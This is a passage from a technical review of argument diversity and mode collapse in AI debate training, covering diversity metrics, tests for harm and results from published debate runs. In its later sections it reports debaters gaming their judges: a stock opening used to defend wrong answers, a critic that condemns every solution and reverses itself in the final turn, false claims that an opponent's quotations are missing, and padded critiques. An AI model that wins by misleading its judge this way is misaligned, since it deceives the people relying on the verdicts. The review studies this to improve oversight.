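where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that the other m − 1 members of the sample include none of argument i's matches.

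If three of five speeches make the same argument, each of those three has two matches and the other two speeches have none. At m = 5 the sample is the whole group, so only the two speeches without matches count as unique, and U₅ = 2/5 = 0.4. At m = 2 each speech is compared with one other. Each of the three has no match half the time, so U₂ = (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.7. The same speeches give different unique rates at different values of m, so unique rates are comparable only at the same m.

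The choice of m also decides what the measure responds to, as three invented critics with 20 speeches each show.

| Critic's 20 speeches | Types | exp(H) | U₂₀ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument, 20 times | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten arguments, twice each | 10 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| One argument 11 times, nine others once each | 10 | 5.3 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The critic with ten evenly used arguments scores highest with m = 2, but with m = 20 it scores the same as the critic with one argument, because none of its speeches is unique. A small m suits a debater because its repertoire is limited and it will repeat itself in any large sample. Unlike entropy, the unique rate is computed directly from the pair labels, so it needs no grouping and avoids the problem with chains.

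Both measures can be taken within a question or across questions, and the two can give opposite impressions. Suppose one critic tests a small case on the tenth of problems where that works and complains of a missing step on all the others. A second critic picks between the same two arguments at random, with the same overall shares. Across questions, their entropies are identical. Within a question, the first critic has an entropy of zero and looks collapsed, although it is the better debater. The difference

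I = H(types over all questions) − average H(types within a question)

measures how far the choice of argument depends on the question. It is 0.33 for the first critic and zero for the second. It is also zero for a critic that makes one complaint everywhere, which is the pattern a trainer should worry about. To compute it, the labels have to be general enough to apply to more than one problem, such as "a step is missing" instead of "line four does not follow from line three". Small samples make I look larger than it is, and shuffling the speeches among questions shows by how much.

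### Measures based on embeddings

Labelling takes time, and many studies skip it by using an encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Average pairwise distance is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs of speeches.

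Average dissimilarity takes little compute and needs no categories, but it is a poor guide to the range of arguments. Critiques of one solution all mention the same symbols and lines, so they score as similar whatever they object to. The average also rises more slowly as variety grows. With k equally common and completely dissimilar types, it is about 1 − 1/k, so a debater that loses four of its eight arguments drops only from 0.88 to 0.75. The average can also hide repetition. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, compared programs that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one program among the most diverse even though it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, because the clusters differed enough from one another to keep the average high.

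The Vendi score, which they proposed instead, ranked the same program last. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n speeches, with 1 on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to one, like shares, and the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is an effective number of different speeches, from 1 when all are identical to n when no two have anything in common. If speeches of the same type have similarity 1 and all others have similarity 0, the score equals exp(H) over types. The five speeches in the earlier example then have eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a Vendi score of 2.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Vendi scores, unlike the older indices from ecology, don't require knowing each type's share or treating all types as equally different.

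The Vendi score can also detect a loss of variety that counting types would miss. Two image generators trained on data with 1,000 types of image produced all 1,000, but their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, against 944 for the training data. Producing some types more often than others accounted for only part of the shortfall.

The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity function, however. If the encoder gives speeches of different types a similarity of 0.5 because they concern the same problem, the score of the five speeches falls from 2.6 to 2.1. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise scores high, so a debater that has started to ramble would look more diverse. The score therefore needs to be used with a measure of quality.

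In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures. They built sets of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time, either the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. A good measure should rank the sets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Average pairwise distance is the most common choice, but it did worse on all three properties, and Su and colleagues advise against it.

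No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a falling score does not show whether arguments have disappeared or one argument has become more common. Results also depended on the encoder. Average pairwise distance detected both the number of categories and their evenness poorly with one encoder and reasonably well with another. The benchmark used single sentences sorted by topic, whereas two debate speeches on the same topic can make opposite cases. For debate, embeddings are best used as an inexpensive way to spot possible narrowing between rounds of labelling.

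### Two measurements on groups of agents

Two studies from 2026 applied such measures to several models working or talking together. Neither trained its agents against a judge, so the studies show how the measures behave on model output but not what debate training does.

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different roles: a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote a short piece of reasoning for each of 100 school mathematics questions. The embeddings of this reasoning had an average cosine similarity of 0.888 and an effective rank of 2.17 out of a possible 3. Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, like the Vendi score, but this study computed it from the singular values of the embeddings themselves. The paper concludes that three agents provide roughly the diversity of two.

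That reading overstates the variety, because effective rank uses singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues the Vendi score uses, and taking roots makes the shares more even. Three embeddings of equal length with a similarity of 0.888 for every pair would have an effective rank of about 2.2 but a Vendi score of only about 1.4. Since the two measures give different numbers for the same texts, a threshold for one cannot be used for the other. Changing the encoder also changed the results, to a similarity of 0.908 and a rank of 2.09. High similarity does not prove that the agents reasoned alike, since three correct solutions to one simple problem should resemble one another.

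The study also shows that effective rank can rise without any change in the agents' reasoning. One variant adjusted the three embeddings until they were at right angles to each other, which raises the effective rank to 3 by construction, and used them to weight the agents' votes. Accuracy did not consistently improve.

Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, had eight open models talk in pairs for ten turns, in 5,760 dialogues. The prompt asked them to solve a puzzle together, to outwit each other in a negotiation, or just to chat. The CORE score multiplies three quantities:

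CORE = [H/log K_max] × [1 − repeated phrases]^α × [1 − similarity of consecutive turns]^β

The first is the entropy of the dialogue's themes, divided by its maximum. The second falls as the share of repeated word sequences rises. The third detects stagnation from the cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive turns. The exponents α and β come from word-frequency statistics. α is the Zipf exponent, which is larger when a few words dominate the text, and β is the Heaps exponent, which is larger when new words keep appearing as the text gets longer.

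Casual conversation averaged 0.247, cooperation 0.163 and competition 0.155. The spread between dialogues was about as large as the averages, so the small difference between cooperation and competition means little. Comparisons are also harder because the exponents came from the generated dialogues and varied with the condition. For example, if half the phrases are repeats, the second factor is 9 per cent lower with the average α for cooperation than with the one for casual conversation, although the repetition is the same.

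A trainer would have to interpret CORE carefully in debates, because good debaters lower the score when they quote the same passage more than once or answer the point their opponent has just made. The score would be more useful for finding breakdowns, such as a negotiation that scored 0.004, in which two models offered each other "a great deal" in the same words turn after turn.

### Four tests of harm

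A falling count of arguments may only mean that the debater has dropped its bad ones, as with the debater in the transitive table that always quotes. A trainer needs evidence from outside the training reward to distinguish this from harmful narrowing, and four tests can provide it.

A judge not used in training can help show whether a debater has learned to exploit the judge it trained on. The trained debater meets the reference model on held-out questions, and both judges decide each debate. The debaters should swap sides, as they did in Arnesen and colleagues' tournaments between checkpoints, because some answers are easier to defend. If the trained debater wins 75 per cent of debates before the training judge and 72 per cent before the new one, its arguments do not depend on one judge's peculiarities. If it wins only 52 per cent before the new judge, much of its advantage was specific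 to the training judge, probably because it learned to exploit that judge. Splitting the results by argument type shows which arguments lost their force. Similar win rates are weaker evidence if the two judges come from the same family of models, since they may share the same errors. A large drop may also mean that the new judge is too weak to follow a good argument, which debates with known answers can reveal.

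**The judge's accuracy.** Win rate in self-play cannot reveal harm in a symmetric debate, because two copies of one model share the wins however bad their arguments are. Accuracy can, if some questions have known answers. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), computed from the numbers of correct solutions accepted (TP) and rejected (FN) and wrong ones accepted (FP) and rejected (TN):

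MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, and so is a judge that accepts 56 of the correct solutions and rejects 19 of the 25 wrong ones. The first has an MCC of 0 by convention, and the second has an MCC of 0.45. Accuracy could therefore rise as the proposer improves, even if the judge had stopped distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

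In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, MCC fell steadily while reward rose. With a trained critic, it stayed stable for much longer, even though the critic had come to rely on two strategies. This is the best available evidence that a narrow critic can still be effective. A pass shows that the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones on typical questions. But losing a refutation that matters for only 2 per cent of questions lowers overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, so the hard cases need a separate score. A fail shows that oversight has become worse, but not that narrowing is the cause, because the wrong answers may have become more persuasive.

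Training a **new opponent** against a frozen copy of the debater estimates how exploitable the debater is. The trainer starts the opponent from the reference model, because one that starts from the debater's current weights may have the same gaps. If the new opponent wins clearly more often than the current one, the debater has a weakness that self-play did not correct. If it doesn't, this search found no such weakness, but a longer or more varied one still might.

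The closest published result compares checkpoints of a single run. Kenton and colleagues had proposers and critics debate opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training and the critic until about 25 per cent. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. This suggests that learning had levelled off, but it does not show that a new opponent would fail to beat these models, because neighbouring checkpoints probably lack the same arguments.

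A win for the new opponent also needs checking against the true answers. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, critics with no word limit won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. A win like this comes from a fault in the judge, and the debater might have lost even with more varied arguments.

The most direct test is to give the critic a wrong solution that someone has already refuted. A trainer can insert an error into a correct solution, or collect real errors that a person or another model has found. Inserted errors are easier to produce but may be easier to spot. The trainer then samples a few hundred critiques each from the critic and the reference model, and counts how many contain the refutation. The critic passes if it still produces the refutation often enough for training to reward it. If only the reference model produces it, training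 has removed something useful. If neither does, the gap was there before training. If the refutation appears in none of 200 critiques, the trainer can be 95 per cent confident that the critic produces it less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. That would be good evidence of a fall from 5 per cent, but not of a fall from 1 per cent.

When the refutation is missing, it helps to ask the critic directly whether the solution is correct. A critic that answers wrongly may be unable to see the error, and more varied speeches would not help it much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the critic's skill at judging correctness mattered, but that the gap between how well a model produces answers and how well it checks them did not predict whether debate would help.

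A critic that answers correctly but never gives the reason may have learned that giving it earns no reward. Kenton and colleagues tested classification and persuasion separately by training critics on a fixed set of solutions with the true labels. Critics rewarded for classifying the solutions became accurate. Those rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy. With such a judge, a critic could correctly classify a solution as wrong yet get little reward for continuing to make the argument that proves it.

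## What trained debaters have converged on

Researchers have published only a few runs in which debaters trained against a judge. In most of them, the debaters picked up a habit visible in their speeches, such as opening with a stock sentence or condemning every solution. Some of these habits helped the judge, and others misled it. They are direct evidence about debate training, whereas most of the results on narrowing so far came from models graded by a program.

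### A stock opening for wrong answers

The earliest runs appear in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech arguing for an answer to a QuALITY question, without seeing the other's speech. Earlier attempts with several rounds had run into trouble because the models failed to engage with their opponents. The debaters trained on 1,586 questions, with 500 others held out for testing.

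In the first experiments, the judge stayed fixed, and the debater learned phrases that tended to win the judge's decision. When it had to defend a wrong answer, it always opened by granting that the other answer might look correct "at first glance", then claimed that a closer look supported its own. This habit stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers as labels.

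A likely reason is that an opening used mainly for wrong answers becomes a sign that the answer is wrong. Suppose the debater opens like this for 90 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. It is then 18 times as likely to use the opening when defending a wrong answer as when defending a right one. A judge with access to the labels can learn to distrust the opening, while a fixed judge keeps rewarding it.

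The stock opening made the wording less varied, but the evidence after it could still have differed from question to question. A count of argument types might therefore have shown no loss of variety.

When the judge was trained too, later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, and the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant. The author read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side. The judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no speeches stayed near 67 per cent. Each figure averages over debaters of different strengths, so the gain came from training the judge. Its verdicts were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

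### More quotation in debate, less in consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters improved. They first trained Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of these and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other 2,010, with a judge picking the best of 32 attempts, so most of the model's early examples had already been selected for persuasiveness. The judge was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before this fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although they defended the right answer in only half the cases.

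In the branching procedure, the debater under training writes two versions of each speech. Two replies in the same branch follow identical earlier speeches, so the judge's final confidence is a fair way to compare them. But an opening's score is an average over two transcripts and also depends on the replies that happened to follow it.

The procedure produced 7,512 pairs of speeches, three for each side of 1,252 questions. After one round of training, the researchers sampled another 7,512 pairs from the improved model and mixed them with the first set. They then restarted training from the model that had only imitated speeches. Half of the final training data therefore came from a model that had never been optimised against this judge.

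Reusing the older data probably limited the narrowing. The runaway feedback described earlier needs many rounds in which a common argument wins, becomes more common and fills the next batch. Here, the trained model's speeches entered the data only once, and the older half still contained arguments the model had begun to drop. A run with hundreds of updates, each on fresh speeches, would be more likely to narrow the arguments.

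The form of the reward mattered too. Standard DPO sets the target preference for the better speech to 1, even when it is only slightly better, and no finite change in the probabilities can reach that target. Arnesen and colleagues tried three graded targets. Two of them produced debaters that won 71 and 67 per cent of debates against a debater trained with standard DPO. Both lost narrowly to the debater trained on the third target, which used the judge's confidence directly. Graded targets therefore produced stronger debaters, but nobody checked whether they also made the arguments more varied.

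The final debater won 82.5 per cent of debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debater than with the earlier one. The clearest change in the speeches was that they contained 96 per cent more quoted words than before. The judge could not read the story, so verified quotations were the only part of a speech it could safely rely on. In this setting, much of what helps a debater win also informs the judge.

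Training consultants in a similar way had different results. Their win rate rose from 36 to about 50 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate. They quoted 70 per cent less than at the start, although the amount varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In its second speeches, the final consultant repeated 98 per cent of its quoted material from the first speech, despite being prompted for new material.

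Arnesen and colleagues also had the speeches judged by an unmodified GPT-4o that had played no part in training. Across checkpoints, win rates with this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The debaters' figure is encouraging, but it shows only that the same checkpoints do well with both judges. If four checkpoints won 40, 55, 70 and 85 per cent of debates with the training judge and 48, 50, 52 and 54 per cent with the new one, the correlation would be 1 even though the improvement was much smaller with the new judge. Both judges are also OpenAI models, so they may share some preferences.

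### Reading the transcripts

The paper prints debates by the original Llama model, the version trained to imitate speeches, and the final debater on the same two randomly chosen questions. These debates are too few to establish how often anything happens, but they show what counting quoted words can miss.

One question is whether a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The final debater, arguing for marriage, quotes his line about needing a wife "for at least a year or two" as proof of a lasting commitment. It also quotes a long passage in which he kicks a broken lift door. Both quotations are genuine, but the first points towards the opposing answer and the second is almost irrelevant. Each still adds as much to the total of quoted words as good evidence would.

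Its opponent then objects that the line about needing a wife is not in the story, and gives what it calls the actual line, which is the same sentence. The opponent had already made a similar accusation in its opening, before it had seen anything from the other side, when it followed two genuine quotations with the remark that "Debater B's quote is not found in the text". The accusation looks like a stock attack that the debater makes whatever the other side has written. Neither of the earlier versions makes it in the printed debates, but two questions are too few to show that training caused it.

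Repetition is even harder to attribute to training. When arguing for marriage, the final debater uses the same three quotations in both speeches. But the original Llama model also begins its second speech with nearly the same paragraphs as its first, and the version trained to imitate speeches gets stuck repeating whole sentences. Training may have changed how the debater repeats itself more than whether it does.

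The difference is sharper for consultants. In both printed examples, the consultant trained only to imitate speeches adds some new quotations in its second speech, while the final consultant copies its first speech almost word for word. In one example, the final consultant also uses ordinary quotation marks instead of the tags that mark a quotation for checking. If the count of quoted words relied on those tags, part of the reported fall in quotation came from this change of format.

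### A prover that hardly changed

Guan and Hou's abstract says that their agents settled on degenerate strategies, but their measurements suggest that the main agent barely learned, rather than collapsed. In their protocol, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives each a probability of being true, and the prover chooses which one to examine next. A stronger model checks the last claim in the chain.

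The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, so it received about 20 updates over a run of at most 100 iterations. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters also left its reward near zero, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

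In a printed example, the smaller claims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stay close to 0.5. These are failures, but they may not be mode collapse. The model's divergence from the reference model is worth checking before making that diagnosis, because if it is close to zero, training hardly changed the model's probabilities and any narrowness was there from the start.

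### A critic that condemned every solution

The clearest case of a harmful habit comes from runs on competition mathematics that another group reported in July 2026. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, played proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection. Some runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, as the judge, and others used Qwen3-30B-A3B itself.

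The proposer chose its own answer, whereas debaters in the QuALITY studies had to defend assigned ones. The researchers had also tried letting both debaters submit a solution. Before any training, the model's range of solutions was so narrow that the two copies often wrote essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued over details that did not matter.

The researchers compared two debate formats. The short one ended with the critique, and the long one added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic. For comparison, they also ran consultancy, which they expected to do worst, and RLVR (direct rewards for correct answers), which they expected to do best. Each update used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems.

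The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats scored between consultancy and RLVR. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start.

The critic, meanwhile, had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, as incomplete and inadequate, using strong, emotive language. In the long format it also reversed its position, first saying that the solution appeared correct and then declaring it wrong in the last turn, which the proposer could not answer. After about 50 updates in this format, the Llama judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same change was slower and smaller with the Qwen judge.

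Proposals improved while the verdicts on them got worse. An invented example shows how both can happen. Early in training, 80 per cent of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so 84 per cent of its verdicts are correct. Later, 90 per cent of solutions are right, but the critic's attacks have reduced acceptance to 20 per cent for right solutions and 5 per cent for wrong ones, so only about 28 per cent of verdicts are correct. The judge is still four times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right. But the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, and the incentive would vanish if the judge rejected everything.

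A developer might therefore accept a critic like this for a while if they plan to use only the proposer's answers, but not if they want to use the judge's verdicts or learn from the critiques where a solution goes wrong.

The researchers blame the rules of the debate. The critic earns its reward only by getting the solution rejected, whether or not its criticism is honest, and it speaks last in both formats. The comparison of judges gives this explanation some support. Condemnation appeared with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, so it probably doesn't exploit a peculiarity of Llama, unless the two models share the weakness. A judge's ability still matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debates between untrained models improved on consultancy when the judge was above a threshold of capability. In the mathematics runs, a more capable judge delayed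 the problem but did not remove it.

The way the runs scored critiques may have made specific objections harder to learn. Each of the eight debates on a problem had its own proposal, and the critic's reward in each debate was measured against its average over all eight. A critique could score well because it was good or because the solution was poor. This added noise to the reward, though it did not favour condemnation on average. A tone that works on every solution is still rewarded consistently, while an objection that fits one solution in fifty has few chances to stand out.

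All the published curves come from one random seed. The researchers say they were hoping for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, and no run left it out. These weaknesses make the ranking of debate and consultancy uncertain, but they matter less for the condemnation, which appeared with both judges and is visible in the transcripts.

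### What the opponent prevented

Arnesen and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether an opponent keeps a debater from such habits. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge reads only one side. In ensembled consultancy, it scores a speaker for each side separately, and the researchers combine the scores. In double consultancy, it reads both speakers together, but neither has seen the other's speeches. Averaged over checkpoints, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 68 per cent for single consultancy, 72 per cent for ensembled and 75 per cent for double.

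Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore comes from the judge hearing and comparing both sides, which doesn't require an opponent during training. The remaining two points could come from the debaters' replies or from what they learned by training against each other. The gap varies with question difficulty. A question counts as harder if the debater would have chosen the wrong answer before preference training.

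| Format | Judge's accuracy, easier questions | Judge's accuracy, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads double consultancy by 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Only about 147 of the 433 questions are in the harder group, so some of that difference may be chance.

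Arnesen and colleagues also isolated the effect of training by giving each debater a single turn. The debaters cannot reply to each other in this format, so a debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. They trained separate debate and consultancy models for this format, and the judge was equally accurate with both at the start. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent had taught the debaters to write speeches that were more useful to the judge, even though they could not answer one another.

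Their explanation is that a speech without evidence looks worse beside one that has it. A consultant has no opponent to present a better case, so if its first speech contains the quotations that work best, it loses little by copying them into the second.

An opponent can discourage a debater's habit only if it can give a better speech and the judge recognises that speech as better. In the early Claude 2 runs, each debater had an opponent and a zero-sum reward, but the stock opening still earned reward because the fixed judge favoured it. False accusations about quotations may persist in QuALITY debates because the judge makes so little use of replies. In the mathematics runs, the critic competed with a solution, never with a fairer critic, and the proposer could not answer the final attack.

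The mathematics runs also had no fixed critic for comparison, so they cannot show whether the proposer gained from the critic's learning or simply from receiving criticism. In the best-of-N experiments described earlier, optimising the critic made no clear difference.

Win rates alone do not separate good habits from bad ones, since quotation and condemnation both raised them. Arnesen and colleagues point out that an easy strategy cannot make judges more accurate if it persuades equally well for true and false claims. A trainer can check this by comparing how often a habit wins when its user is right and when its user is wrong. In the invented example, condemnation wins 95 per cent of the time against wrong solutions and 80 per cent against right ones, a gap of 15 points, down from 50 before the critic adopted it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training on mathematics can also counteract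 judge exploitation, compared with training a single model directly on the judge's reward.

### The count that is missing

None of these studies measured how many distinct arguments a debater could make on one question, or how that number changed during training. The figures they report can change independently of that number. A consultant that always copies its first speech into its second might still write 20 different first speeches on the same question, and a debater that never repeats itself within a debate might make the same case in every debate on that question. A debater that quotes twice as many words might be quoting more passages, longer passages or the same few passages in every speech.

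The harsh critic is not a clear case of mode collapse. The reports describe its tone and verdict, but a critic can be equally harsh about a missing case on one problem and a wrong formula on the next. The group published transcripts for 20 randomly chosen problems at each of six checkpoints, so anyone can check whether the critic names different faults. Twenty problems are enough to reveal a critic that repeats one complaint, but too few to show that a rare objection has disappeared. An objection that appears in 5 per cent of critiques would be absent from 36 per cent of samples of that size.

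The branching procedure offers a better opportunity to measure the unique rate, because it already produces pairs of opening speeches for the same side of the same question, written in the same situation. The share of pairs that make different cases is the unique rate at m = 2. With 1,252 questions and two sides, each round has 2,504 opening pairs. The first round comes from the model before preference training and the second from the model after one round of it, so comparing their unique rates would show whether training had narrowed the openings.

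With that many pairs, a change of about 3 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. At the price Kim and colleagues paid to label essays, labelling all 5,008 pairs would cost about $5, plus the cost of summarising the speeches. Anyone who trains debaters on pairs of speeches could add this measurement without running another debate.

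## Prompting for different arguments, and what it costs in strength

Debaters are trained from models that already produce a narrow range of arguments, and training can only narrow it further. A prompt can recover some of the missing arguments without changing any weights. This usually makes the average speech weaker, though the best speech in a varied batch may be stronger than the best in a uniform one.

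### People and models on the same 195 questions

Kim and colleagues used the labelling method and unique rate described in the measurement section to compare people with models that had not been trained as debaters. Their main collection has 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series in which invited writers answered contested questions. A second collection has 448 longer pieces from 61 Boston Review forums. Models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

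The first prompt contained only the question. Each model answered several times, and the researchers took one representative main argument from each. In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that advertising keeps the obsession going, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

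The 3.4 per cent measures agreement between models from five different companies. Two copies of one model, as in self-play, probably agree at least as much, and replacing one copy with another company's model may add less variety than trainers hope. The human figure is probably somewhat high, because editors tend to invite panellists who disagree. Memorised debates do not seem to explain the gap. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended, 84.0 per cent of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'.

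A second prompt asked each model for a set of essays with central claims as different as possible. Unique rates rose to between 45 per cent for GPT and 82 per cent for Gemini, higher than the human rate. But each model recovered only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments. All five together recovered 73.9 per cent, including nearly every argument made by several people but only 67.8 per cent of those made by a single writer.

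The models also made arguments that matched nothing a human writer had said. These made up 40 to 52 per cent of the varied sets, depending on the model. One was that sterilisation is a barrier to authentic human connection. Such arguments may still be sound, since five or so writers per debate cannot cover everything worth saying. But Kim and colleagues measured only how much the arguments differed, so a high unique rate after prompting for different arguments does not show that the new ones are good.

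The models' supporting arguments were also less varied. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0 per cent of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models' under the plain prompt and 22.9 per cent when the prompt asked for variety. People tended to cite a particular case or a concrete measure, while models tended to cite a general principle. This result matters most for debates with assigned answers, where the main claim is fixed and all the variety has to come from the supporting arguments.

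*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, produced more varied outputs than the data they were meant to match. A trainer should therefore measure how varied the reference model's outputs are before trying to make them more varied.

### Why common arguments score well

Kim and colleagues also tested whether automatic evaluators favour common arguments. They used two reward models trained on human preferences, two methods of prompting a language model to act as a judge, a scorer of argument quality and a reward model for creative writing. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators favoured the essays with shared arguments, in 59 to 75 per cent of debates for human essays and 62 to 72 per cent for model essays. Only one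 of the twelve results could easily be due to chance.

If a debate judge has the same preference, a rare argument earns less reward than an equally sound common one, and training makes it rarer. The preference may be partly justified, since some arguments are common because they are good. It may also not carry over to debate, because the evaluators scored separate essays, while a debate judge compares two opposed cases and can often check quotations. A trainer can test their judge by writing two sound speeches for the same correct answer, one using a common argument and the other a rare one, and running each against the same opponent.

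Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the preference back to human raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, which the researchers call typicality bias. They model the reward for an output y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is the output's real merit, π_ref(y) is its probability in the base model, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more probable answer still got the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

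Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight b gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/b), with γ = 1 + α/b

Training raises the reference ratio between two equally good arguments to the power γ, which is 1 without the bias, so the ratio then stays the same. In the earlier example, the critic complained of a missing step four times as often as it tested a small case. If α is 0.05, the judge gives the complaint a bonus of about 7 percentage points for being four times as common. At b = 0.05, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. At b = 0.01, γ is 6 and the ratio exceeds 4,000 to 1.

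These values for α are invented. The fitted values come from people rating an assistant's answers, and nobody has published an estimate for a debate judge.

### Asking for a set of answers

When a model writes eight speeches in separate calls, no call has the other speeches in its context, so the model can produce the most likely speech every time. If one call asks for eight different speeches, the model writes each one with the earlier ones in context and an instruction not to repeat them.

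Verbalized sampling, a method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also asks for a probability with each answer, typically for five answers per prompt. They argue that the most likely reply depends on the form of the request. A request for one joke gets the stereotypical joke, while a request for a distribution gets something closer to the spread of jokes in the base model's training data. When they asked for US states one at a time, the models kept naming California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet, asked for a distribution instead, gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large training corpus.

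On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high for diversity as asking for one answer at a time. The score is the average distance between embeddings, a measure Su and colleagues advise against. But human raters, who scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), broadly confirmed the result.

| Task | One answer per call | A list | A list with probabilities |
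|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for a list, or worse. On simple questions with many right answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities with the plain list and 87.2 per cent with probabilities added. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent. A trainer could reasonably start with the list and add probabilities only if they help.

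Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses by asking the model only for those it gave a probability below some threshold, and lowering the threshold increased the variety further. A critic might be asked for five objections, each of which it would raise less than one time in ten. The model's stated probabilities are estimates, so the trainer would still have to check how rare the objections are.

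In the poem task, both the plain list and the basic form of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. In those larger models, versions that had the model reason first or spread the requests over several turns improved quality. Very long lists also made the outputs worse. Debate speeches can run to hundreds of words, so it makes sense to request a list of short approaches and then write each speech in a separate call.

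### Roles and strategies

Another way to get variety is to give each copy of the model a different persona. Kim and colleagues tried this with a third prompt, which supplied one human writer's main argument, biography and tone. When they kept the model fixed and changed the writer, 18.4 per cent of supporting arguments were unique, still less than half the human rate. The solver, verifier and expert in the three-agent committee described earlier also produced very similar reasoning, despite their different roles.

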